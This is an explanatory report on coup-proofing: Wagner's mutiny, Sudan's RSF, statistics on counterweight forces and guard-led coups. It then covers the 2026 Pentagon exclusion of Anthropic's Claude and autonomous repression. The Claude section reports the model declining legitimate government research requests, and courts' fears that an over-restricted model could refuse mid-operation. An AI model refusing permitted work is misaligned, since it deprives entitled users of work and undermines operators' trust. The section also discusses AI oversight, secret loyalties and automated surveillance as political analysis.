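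This much larger Wagner could not pay for itself. Putin said after the mutiny that the state had given it 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023. Prigozhin's catering business had earned almost as much from feeding the army. Wagner also got its shells from the defence ministry, and early in 2023 Prigozhin accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding them. In May he filmed himself among the bodies of his men, shouting at Shoigu and Gerasimov by name. Meanwhile, the ministry had begun recruiting prisoners for its own units and had stopped him from recruiting in prisons.

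### One day in June

On 10 June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Prigozhin refused the next day, and on 13 June Putin publicly backed the ministry. Prigozhin later said that hardly any of his men had agreed to sign and that Wagner would have ceased to exist on 1 July.

On the evening of 23 June, Prigozhin claimed that the army had fired missiles at one of his camps, which the ministry denied. By morning his men held the headquarters in Rostov-on-Don from which Russia was directing much of the war. Another column drove north and, by his account, came within 200 kilometres of Moscow. It shot down several aircraft and killed about a dozen airmen. Prigozhin said he had 25,000 fighters, but Western estimates of how many took part were much lower.

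Putin called the mutiny treason. Few soldiers tried to stop it, and hardly any joined. The National Guard, an internal force that Putin had created in 2016 and put under his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov, did not block the column either. Days later, Zolotov said the Guard would receive tanks, which would bring it closer to Quinlivan's standard for a parallel force.

That evening Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, announced a deal. Prigozhin would go to Belarus, prosecutors would drop the charges, and his men could sign army contracts, go home or follow him. Putin met Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin on 29 June. He later told the newspaper *Kommersant* that he had offered to let them keep serving together under another Wagner officer. He said many of them nodded, but Prigozhin, who was sitting in front and could not see them, answered that the men did not agree.

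Prigozhin and Utkin died on 23 August when their plane crashed between Moscow and St Petersburg. Western officials think someone destroyed it deliberately, and many suspect the Kremlin, which denies involvement. Putin said investigators had found fragments of hand grenades in the bodies.

Wagner had already handed over its heavy weapons. Some of its men joined the National Guard or the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov's forces. In Africa, the defence ministry set up Africa Corps, which hired many Wagner veterans. Africa Corps took over from Wagner in Mali in June 2025, but Wagner stayed longer in the Central African Republic. allAfrica's *Gold and Mercenaries* reports that the Kremlin also shifted its support from Hemedti to Burhan. Wagner's ties to the RSF seem to have survived that shift, since Sudan Tribune describes a trade of gold for weapons between the RSF and Wagner-linked outposts across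 the border.

### Why a merger can start a fight

A merger threatens a commander who has his own income because he loses both the income and the men who protect it, so a generous offer may not reassure him. To apply the loyalty price formula, suppose power is worth 100 to him, he loses 20 if a revolt fails, and his force has a 0.4 chance of winning. A revolt is then worth (0.4 × 100) − (0.6 × 20) = 28. He has no reason to rebel while his mines and his command bring him 50, but he does if the merger would leave him with 10.

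The government could promise him 30 to accept. But once his men are scattered among army units, his chance of winning might fall to 0.1, and a revolt would be worth 10 − 18 = −8. The government could then stop paying him without provoking a revolt. He knows this, so he has a reason to fight while he still has his force. The numbers are only an illustration, but they help explain the dispute in Sudan over whether to merge the forces in two years or ten. A longer timetable would have let Hemedti keep the force he needed to make the government honor the bargain.

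Hemedti fits this account better than Prigozhin, whose force in Ukraine relied mostly on state money. Prigozhin stood to lose his command and, with it, his value to Putin. Orders to merge do not always lead to revolt. Kadyrov's Akhmat unit signed its contract with the ministry two days after the order. Kadyrov lost little by this, because he still ruled Chechnya and kept control of the men.

### Why only one became a civil war

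Both commanders had reason to resist, but only Hemedti could keep fighting. He had gold, a foreign backer, and recruits from Darfur, where the long borders were open. Prigozhin had no territory in Russia, and his men would have run out of shells and fuel within days or weeks. The RSF also had nearly as many men as Sudan's army and already had bases in the capital. Wagner had at most 25,000 men against a state with more than a million under arms, and it had to drive about 1,000 kilometres to reach Moscow.

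De Bruin links counterbalancing to a greater risk that a coup attempt becomes a civil war, and Sudan suggests that the risk is higher when the ruler who set the forces against each other is gone. Prigozhin said his quarrel was with Shoigu and Gerasimov and that he did not want to overthrow Putin, so Putin could offer him terms without giving up his own position. Sudan had no ruler who was independent of both sides. Bashir was in custody, and Burhan, who as head of state might have settled a dispute between the army and the RSF, also commanded the army.

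## What statistics on coups show about parallel forces

Saddam Hussein's overlapping armies helped keep him in power for almost 24 years, while Sudan's Rapid Support Forces helped overthrow the president who had created them. Neither case shows what usually happens, so political scientists have counted coups and parallel forces across many countries. Most agree that parallel forces make a coup less likely to succeed, but they disagree about whether the forces stop soldiers from attempting one.

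### Counting counterweights

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, has built the most detailed dataset on the subject. *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin 2021) presents this State Security Forces dataset, which runs from 1960 to 2010. According to *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021), it covers 110 countries and draws on more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources. For each force she recorded who supervised it, who served in it, what weapons it had and where it was based.

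In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin explained that she counts a force as a counterweight if it meets two conditions. It must report to the regime outside the military chain of command, for example through the interior ministry or directly to the president, and it must have access to the centres of power that plotters would try to seize. A presidential guard normally qualifies, but a border force hundreds of kilometres from the capital does not, however loyal it is. Quinlivan also required a parallel force to have the same heavy weapons as the army, so De Bruin's count can include lightly armed militias that his definition would exclude.

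Unlike Quinlivan, De Bruin also includes rulers who counterbalanced and fell, so she can compare them with the survivors.

### Why coups fail more often against counterweights

De Bruin finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. Differences in military strength probably do not explain this, because she found only weak links between an army's strength and either counterbalancing or the success of coups. She considers two other explanations. Plotters may find it hard to line up support in advance because commanders of separate forces seldom meet, or members of the parallel force may resist because they expect a new government to demote or disband them. She compared these explanations in 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, she found that resistance, or the threat of it, mattered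 much more than poor coordination.

One of her cases is Kenya under President Daniel arap Moi. On 1 August 1982, air force men seized the radio station in Nairobi and announced that they had taken power. Loyal army troops and the General Service Unit, a paramilitary police force, defeated them within a day. Armed resistance by even a single unit also makes officers waiting in their barracks unsure who will win, and they usually want to join the winner.

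*If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines a more specific benefit of a parallel force, which is that it can keep plotters from capturing the leader. Matthews collected data on what happened to the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, almost exactly half of which succeeded. With other factors held constant, he estimates that a coup has about an 84 percent chance of success if the plotters capture the leader and 25 percent if they do not. Plotters have a 56 percent chance of capturing a leader who has no presidential guard and a 28 percent chance if he has one. A guard helps even when a general leads the coup, reducing the chance of capture from 69 to 39 percent.

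South Vietnam and Bangladesh illustrate the difference. Rebel paratroopers surrounded President Ngo Dinh Diem's palace in Saigon in November 1960, but his guard held them off until loyal divisions arrived from outside the city. Diem stayed in power for three more years. Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the president of Bangladesh, had a militia of about 30,000 men but no dedicated guard. In August 1975 soldiers shot their way into his house and killed him, while other rebels kept the militia in its bases.

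These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a guard reduces a coup's chance of success, although Matthews does not make this calculation. Without a guard, the chance is (0.56 × 0.84) + (0.44 × 0.25), or about 58 percent. With one, it is (0.28 × 0.84) + (0.72 × 0.25), or about 42 percent. The estimate assumes that a guard affects the outcome only by preventing capture. It also applies only to guards that are not part of the plot, because Matthews's analysis of capture excludes coups that guards helped to plan.

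In Matthews's model, the number of counterweights a ruler has is not significantly related to whether a coup succeeds once the model controls for the leader's capture. The apparent conflict with De Bruin's result may not be real, because if counterweights work partly by preventing capture, controlling for capture removes that part of their effect from the estimate. Data on counterweights were also missing for many of the coups, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

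A coup can also fail even after the rebels capture the ruler. Rebel officers in Panama held the country's military leader, Manuel Noriega, for several hours in October 1989. Units loyal to him retook his headquarters, and he had the leader of the coup killed.

### When a new force provokes the army

Counterweights make coups less likely to succeed, but De Bruin does not find that they make attempts rarer. According to Hamilton College's summary of her 2018 article, creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Officers may see the new force as a threat to their budget and status, and they have a reason to act before it is fully armed.

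A ruler's risk of losing power to a coup in any year is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. If a counterweight reduces the chance of success from 58 to 42 percent, as in the estimate above, attempts would have to become about 39 percent more frequent before the ruler was worse off. A new force can therefore provoke some extra attempts and still protect him. But if the army attempts a coup in the first year, he may not live to benefit. De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) suggests that these risks explain why counterbalancing is not more widespread.

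The risk of a coup attempt seems to depend on the type of parallel force. The Strategy Bridge reports De Bruin's finding that new popular militias and new intelligence services raise the risk in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. Those last two may still raise the risk, because a modest effect can be hard to detect in events as rare as coups.

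De Bruin also compares four rulers who created counterweights in the 1960s and early 1970s.

| Country and period | Ruler | New force | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 1960–66 | Kwame Nkrumah | Presidential guard | The army and police overthrew him in February 1966 |
| Mali, 1960–68 | Modibo Keita | Popular militia | Young officers overthrew him in November 1968 |
| Sierra Leone, 1968–74 | Siaka Stevens | Paramilitary police | He ruled until he retired in 1985 |
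| Cuba, 1959–65 | Fidel Castro | Paramilitary police | He ruled until illness forced him to step aside in 2006 |

Nkrumah's guard regiment was better equipped than the rest of the army, and in 1965 he took it out of the army's chain of command. According to Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups* (2020), the officers who overthrew him acted to preserve their status. They struck while he was on a trip to Asia. Some of the guard fought back at his official residence but surrendered after a few hours. The officers had other complaints too. Their radio announcement accused Nkrumah of suspending the law and running the country as his own property, and Ghana's economy was in serious trouble.

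In Mali, Keita's militiamen set up roadblocks and harassed soldiers as well as civilians. Powell (2017) mentions in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that Stevens, by contrast, disarmed the army of Sierra Leone while he built up his Internal Security Unit. The army had little chance against this new police force. Stevens had also survived a coup attempt in 1971 with the help of troops from neighbouring Guinea, who then stayed to protect him for about two years.

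Mali and Sierra Leone fit De Bruin's statistics, since Mali's militia provoked the army and Sierra Leone's police force did not. Ghana fits less well, because its new force was a presidential guard, and presidential guards show no clear effect in the larger data. Cuba is even harder to use as evidence. Castro created a huge popular militia and new police forces in 1959 and the army did not rebel, but a ruler who inherits his army cannot easily copy this. Castro's guerrillas had just defeated and dissolved the old army, so few officers remained to resent the new forces.

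### Fearful rulers build more forces

The hardest problem in this research is that rulers build counterweights when they fear a coup. If rulers with new forces often face coup attempts, the forces may have provoked them, or the rulers may have been right to be afraid. De Bruin thinks new forces do provoke attempts but acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the other explanation.

Comparing rulers who built parallel forces with rulers who didn't can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 rulers each face a 10 percent chance of a coup attempt in a year, and another 100 each face a 2 percent chance. Sixty rulers in the first group and ten in the second build a new force. If the forces have no effect, the 70 rulers who built them can expect about 6.2 attempts, a rate of 9 percent, while the other 130 can expect about 5.8, a rate of 4.5 percent. The forces would appear to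 have doubled the risk. Even if they prevented a quarter of the attempts against the rulers who built them, the forces would still look harmful, because those rulers would have a rate of 6.6 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for the others.

De Bruin reduces the problem by looking at the year after a ruler creates a force. A danger that had existed for decades would not suddenly increase in that year, but a ruler who has just heard of a plot may build a force at once, and the plotters may go ahead anyway. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) also looks at timing, by examining how a failed coup affects counterbalancing. A ruler who has just defeated his opponents may be able to build a rival force while the army is too weak to object.

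This problem matters less for the finding that coups succeed less often against counterweights, though plotters also choose when to act. If a counterweight discourages the weakest plots, the remaining attempts should be better planned and more likely to succeed, and De Bruin would then be underestimating the protection. De Bruin could instead be overestimating it if only rulers who already have a firm hold on the army can risk creating a rival to it.

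Other researchers have reached different conclusions about coup attempts. Powell's *Coups and Conflict* (2012) finds that coup-proofing is effective at preventing coups, and his 2017 article lists Pilster and Böhmelt among those who agree. Gutmann, an economist at the University of Hamburg who worked with Martin Gassebner on a 2016 study of the causes of coups, writes in a review of De Bruin's book that his own research left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He considers this consistent with her findings, but would have liked her to test whether her results on coup success hold up with other measures of counterbalancing.

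The results could depend heavily on how parallel forces are measured. Pilster and Böhmelt use the "effective number" of ground forces, which they calculate by squaring each force's share of the troops, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Two forces of equal size give 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. An army with 95 percent of the troops and a guard with 5 percent give about 1.1, close to the 1 that an army with no rival would give. A small palace guard therefore barely changes this measure, whereas De Bruin's dataset would count it in full. Matthews's results suggest that such a guard can decide whether a coup succeeds.

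The findings also depend on the period over which researchers measure the risk of a coup. In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht finds that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became rarer between 1950 and 2013, but that rulers also stayed in office longer, and their risk of falling to a coup at some point during their rule stayed the same.

Both can be true. Suppose every ruler has a one-in-three chance of eventually losing power to a coup. If a country's rulers last five years on average, it will have 12 of them in 60 years and about four successful coups. If they last 20 years, it will have three rulers and about one successful coup. The longer-lasting rulers hold power four times as long, but each is just as likely to lose it to a coup eventually.

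Albrecht finds that plotters tend to act just after a change of ruler or when a ruler has become a lame duck after too many years in office. Tunisia's president Habib Bourguiba was 84 and had led the country for three decades when his prime minister, Ben Ali, removed him in 1987. Coups are more likely to succeed when the military's top commanders support them. Coup-proofing can break a cycle of repeated coups, but Albrecht's evidence suggests that it does not make officers generally less willing to attempt one.

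### How coup-proofing affects wars

Most coups end quickly, and just under half involve deaths, according to *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019). An armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war, because its resistance can prolong the fighting without defeating the plotters. Few coup attempts escalate this way.

De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. The first, in September 1963, was bloodless. General Elías Wessin y Wessin helped lead it, so the separate armoured force he commanded was on the plotters' side. In April 1965 rebel officers overthrew the government that had followed, but Wessin's force, along with the air force, attacked them and turned the coup into a war. The rebels handed out weapons to civilians, and the fighting killed thousands of people. The United States sent in more than 20,000 troops.

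Parallel forces can also encourage rebellions unrelated to a coup. Powell studied authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing was associated with a considerably higher risk of civil war when the risk of a coup was also high. When the risk of a coup was low, coup-proofing made no difference. He argues that the best troops in such countries often belong to the ruler's own units. Rulers can send these troops against rebels when they feel safe, but keep them in the capital when they fear a coup.

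By 2014, Iraq's prime minister Nuri al-Maliki had expanded a special operations force to about 10,000 men and put it under his direct control. That June, up to 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from some 800 fighters of the Islamic State, a jihadist group, in northern Iraq. In August, with rivals pressing him to resign, Maliki deployed elite troops around Baghdad, but he gave up his post a few days later. Saddam Hussein had instead risked having less protection at home after 1986, when he sent his Republican Guard to fight Iran.

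Pilster and Böhmelt found that coup-proofed states lose more of their own soldiers for each enemy they kill. Their measure gives the same score to a ruler who sends his guard to the front and one who keeps it at home, though the two armies may fight very differently. Coup-proofed states also tend to be dictatorships, which may fight badly for other reasons. Talmadge's comparison of Saddam's forces before and after 1986 avoids this second problem and supports their conclusion.

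Rulers accept these costs because coups are the main threat to them. Powell cites data on more than 500 leaders who lost office by irregular means such as coups, revolts and assassinations. Coups removed more of them than all other causes combined, and more than five times as many as rebellions did.

### Coups by the guards themselves

A presidential guard lives beside the president, so it can protect him from capture, but it can also capture him more easily than anyone else can. Guards have led several coups in Africa since 2008.

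| Coup | What came before it | What other forces did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritania, August 2008 | The president dismissed the guard's commander | Did not resist | The commander took power |
| Burkina Faso, September 2015 | A commission recommended disbanding the guard | Army units marched on the capital | The coup failed within about a week |
| Niger, July 2023 | The president planned to retire the guard's commander | The army command endorsed the coup the next day | The commander took power |
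| Gabon, August 2023 | Officials declared that the president had won a disputed election | Did not resist | The commander took power |

In Niger, General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded the presidential guard since 2011 and protected the presidential residence during a coup attempt in 2021. President Mohamed Bazoum then cut the guard from 2,000 men to about 700, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). Multiple reports say Bazoum planned to force Tchiani into retirement within days. Tchiani detained Bazoum on 26 July 2023.

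Bazoum was trying to make the guard less dangerous, but he took away its reasons for loyalty faster than he reduced a coup's chance of success. His home was inside the guard's base, so 700 men could hold him as easily as 2,000. Tchiani was about to lose his command, so he had little to gain by staying loyal.

Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had not threatened his guard in this way. His family had ruled since 1967, and he had been in poor health since a stroke in 2018. On 30 August 2023, minutes after officials announced that he had won a third term, officers appeared on television and annulled the election. General Brice Oligui Nguema, the commander of the Republican Guard and a relative of Bongo's, became the country's leader. This looks more like the lame-duck coups that Albrecht describes in the Middle East. The guard could expect to do better under its own commander than under a sick president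 whose victory many voters did not believe.

Three of the four coups followed a threat to the guard or its commander, but we can't judge from them how dangerous such threats usually are, because presidents also replace guard commanders without trouble and those cases rarely make the news. A guard can also lose when other forces fight it, as happened in Burkina Faso. The guard there was better armed than most army units but had few supporters outside the capital, and the transitional government disbanded it after the coup failed.

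Two takeover attempts in late 2025 had opposite outcomes. In Guinea-Bissau, the head of the president's own military office announced a takeover in November. Another general became transitional president, and opposition politicians claimed that the president had arranged the coup himself to avoid losing an election. In Benin the next month, rebel soldiers attacked President Patrice Talon's residence, but his Republican Guard held them off, and Nigeria sent aircraft to help defeat them.

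An article in the Journal of Democracy uses Benin to warn of an "elite-forces trap". West African governments, often with American support, have built up elite units to fight jihadists without paying enough attention to who controls them. The training and weapons that help these units fight rebels in the countryside would also be useful in a coup.

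## The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in 2026

Unlike the guards, militias and mercenaries in the earlier cases, the AI company Anthropic has no armed men who could turn on a ruler. But in 2026 it disagreed with the United States Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, over who decides how the military uses AI. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic excluded two of these, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that work without human control. The department then barred Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

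### From contract to ultimatum

Claude is Anthropic's large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text. It can answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes its history with the military in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

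The military version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all remaining restrictions, and Anthropic dropped all but two.

Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. It objected to surveillance partly because, as its chief executive Dario Amodei argued, AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an American agency that promised to use Claude only lawfully could still buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant and use Claude to combine millions of them into personal profiles.

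On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

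Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. His chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

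### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and had to do so in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing its wider bans. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing military supplies during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Anthropic could therefore work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon.

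Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
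| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion from the department's supply chain |

The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must mean something hostile, like the words before it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation, whatever Anthropic's reason for doing so. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he accepted the company had "noble intentions".

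Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Her reading seems closer to the law's evident purpose, though the wording allows Katsas's. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority also resolved doubts about the wording in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

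The difference between the laws does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that Hegseth wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised the administration. Just after the designation, his department was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here". It was also discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, which would be strange if it feared sabotage. Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, which went much further than a customer choosing another supplier. Those wider bans may have been punishment even if the narrower exclusion was not. But both designations came from the same official on the same day, after the same quarrel, so the two findings are hard to reconcile.

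On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Lawfare).

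The exclusion has been incomplete. By mid-October the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe. The military also used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

### The fear of a refusal in the middle of an operation

The appeals court based its decision on the danger that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he called the possibility that over-restricted models could shut down and cause operations to fail "deeply sobering".

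The majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. This appears to be a 2025 case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin also discusses. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem after the model refused some requests. The incident shows that Claude can decline legitimate government work, but it did not involve Claude Gov.

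The other incident was a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record, the operation was the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. The department said the dispute left it unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Amodei has said Anthropic never objected to any particular military operation. Claude did not fail during combat in either incident.

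The courts also described Anthropic's power to enforce its limits differently. Lin treated it as undisputed that, for the military, the two exclusions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. The government first based its case on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to the deployed model, but later abandoned that claim. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

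Katsas instead wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual limits through training. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a supplier that cannot reach a model already running on a military network still trains the next version and could make it decline more requests. So the department had some reason to worry about future versions, even though the evidence about Claude Gov was thin. But every major AI developer trains its models to decline some requests, so by this reasoning any of them could be a supply chain risk.

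### The soldier in Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic reasons that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and that replacing those people with AI could remove this check.

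Tunisia's army in 2011 and Venezuela's generals in 2002 show why this check matters. The constitution also limits how Claude can disobey. It gives its highest priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, so Claude may decline a task but should not resist when authorised people tell it to stop. A Claude that behaved as intended therefore could not stage anything like a coup. Because Anthropic publishes these limits, they differ from a secret loyalty, in which an AI system covertly serves someone other than its apparent master.

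The constitution is weaker evidence about how Claude Gov would behave. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. It also warns that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always act as the document describes. Even a model that had fully learned to follow the soldier's example would depend on its operators for information. A soldier can see whether a crowd is armed, but a model that receives only a written report may have no way to check.

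Both excluded uses could make an order like the one in the soldier comparison easier to carry out, although the contract dispute did not involve such an order. Mass surveillance helps a government find its opponents before they gather, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Amodei's concern was political as well as technical. He had made a similar argument in a January essay, which called for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

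### Who should decide

The government's supporters argue that voters can hold a president accountable for a war but cannot remove the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

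This argument has some merit. Soldiers decide individually whether to refuse an order, and those who obey can act without the others. A company's executives could decide for every copy of a model the army uses. They might be wrong, or they might use their position to bargain for something else. Rulers in Russia and Sudan came to regret depending on commanders, Prigozhin and Hemedti, who had businesses of their own. Anthropic was much less threatening than either man because it had no troops to send against the capital. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

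The case for letting suppliers refuse depends on how much protection the law already gives. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic excluded. If so, Anthropic's terms would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was over who has the final say. A promise to act lawfully restrains a government only if someone else can decide what is lawful. Hitler's cabinet, for example, declared the Röhm murders legal afterwards. American courts can still rule against the president, as Judge Lin did, so a supplier's refusal is less necessary in the United States today. It would matter more if the courts lost that power, but by then refusing might be much harder.

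Nobody disputes that the department can buy its AI elsewhere, but the two sides disagree about whether it can also penalise a company for refusing its demands. Henderson warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The penalty affects whether refusal can work as a check. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, about one ten-thousandth of its almost $2 trillion valuation when it went public in November. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A company of that size could survive such a loss, but a smaller one that depended on defence contractors would probably have given in.

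### The other suppliers

The comparison with soldiers who refuse to shoot has clear limits. Nobody alleged that Trump or Hegseth was using Claude to seize power, and Anthropic objected to possible future uses, not to an order it had received. The Pentagon also had alternatives to Claude. By 1 May 2026, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Chávez, by contrast, had no other force ready when his generals refused to send troops into Caracas in 2002.

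Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so these companies presumably accepted it, though their full terms are not public. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's ban on Anthropic and published part of the text. That part allows all lawful purposes and says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This sounds close to Anthropic's condition, but the department can change its own policy, and Anthropic wanted a limit that would stay in place if it did.

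A supplier's refusal therefore has little effect while its competitors are willing to sell. It would matter more if several leading companies insisted on the same limits, or if one company's model were much better than the rest. The companies that signed also depend on staff who may disagree with them. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, and the Pentagon needs people like them to build and maintain the models it buys.

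## How many people an automated force still needs

If machines could do most of the work of soldiers and police, a ruler might need the loyalty of far fewer people. The political scientist Heather Roff made this argument in 2016 on the blog Duck of Minerva. Most debate about autonomous weapons then concerned wars between states, but Roff thought authoritarian rulers would want them for use at home. No ruler is known to have put down an uprising with robots, but Ukraine has used thousands of them against Russia, and its experience gives some idea of how many people such a force needs.

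### The people a ruler has to reward

Roff starts from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules. To stay in power, the ruler needs the support of part of it, the winning coalition, and keeps that support by rewarding the coalition's members. A smaller coalition costs less to reward. If the selectorate is large, coalition members also have a reason to stay loyal, because they know a new ruler could easily replace them.

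Rulers have always had to reward the people who use force for them, because people are, in Roff's words, "corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". Autonomous weapons would not need rewards. If a ruler linked such weapons to systems that track people's movements and social media, he could intimidate members of his coalition instead of paying them.

Roff considers the objection that rulers also need large bureaucracies, whose staff want something in return. She accepts that this has been true so far, but replies that every regime until now has had to rely on people to terrorise the population. Her reply is more convincing for the police than for the rest of the state. A ruler could threaten a tax official with a machine, but he would still need the official to collect the taxes. Fear also makes people less useful. Saddam Hussein's officers, for example, hid their losses from him because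 they were afraid.

A reader's comment beneath Roff's post points out that a ruler could benefit long before weapons become fully autonomous. Even if riot-control robots needed a lot of remote supervision, they could require fewer operators than the number of riot police they replaced. The operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could guard them and digital records would show what each had done. With no officers to protect, the police could also use less force and so give protesters fewer martyrs to rally around.

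Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 people are reliably loyal to the ruler and he can tell who they are. To find 10,000 loyal soldiers, he would need a population of 500,000. If 200 operators could do the same work, he would need a population of only 10,000. Saddam's tribe had too few young men to fill a brigade, but it had twelve times as many as the 200 operators in this example.

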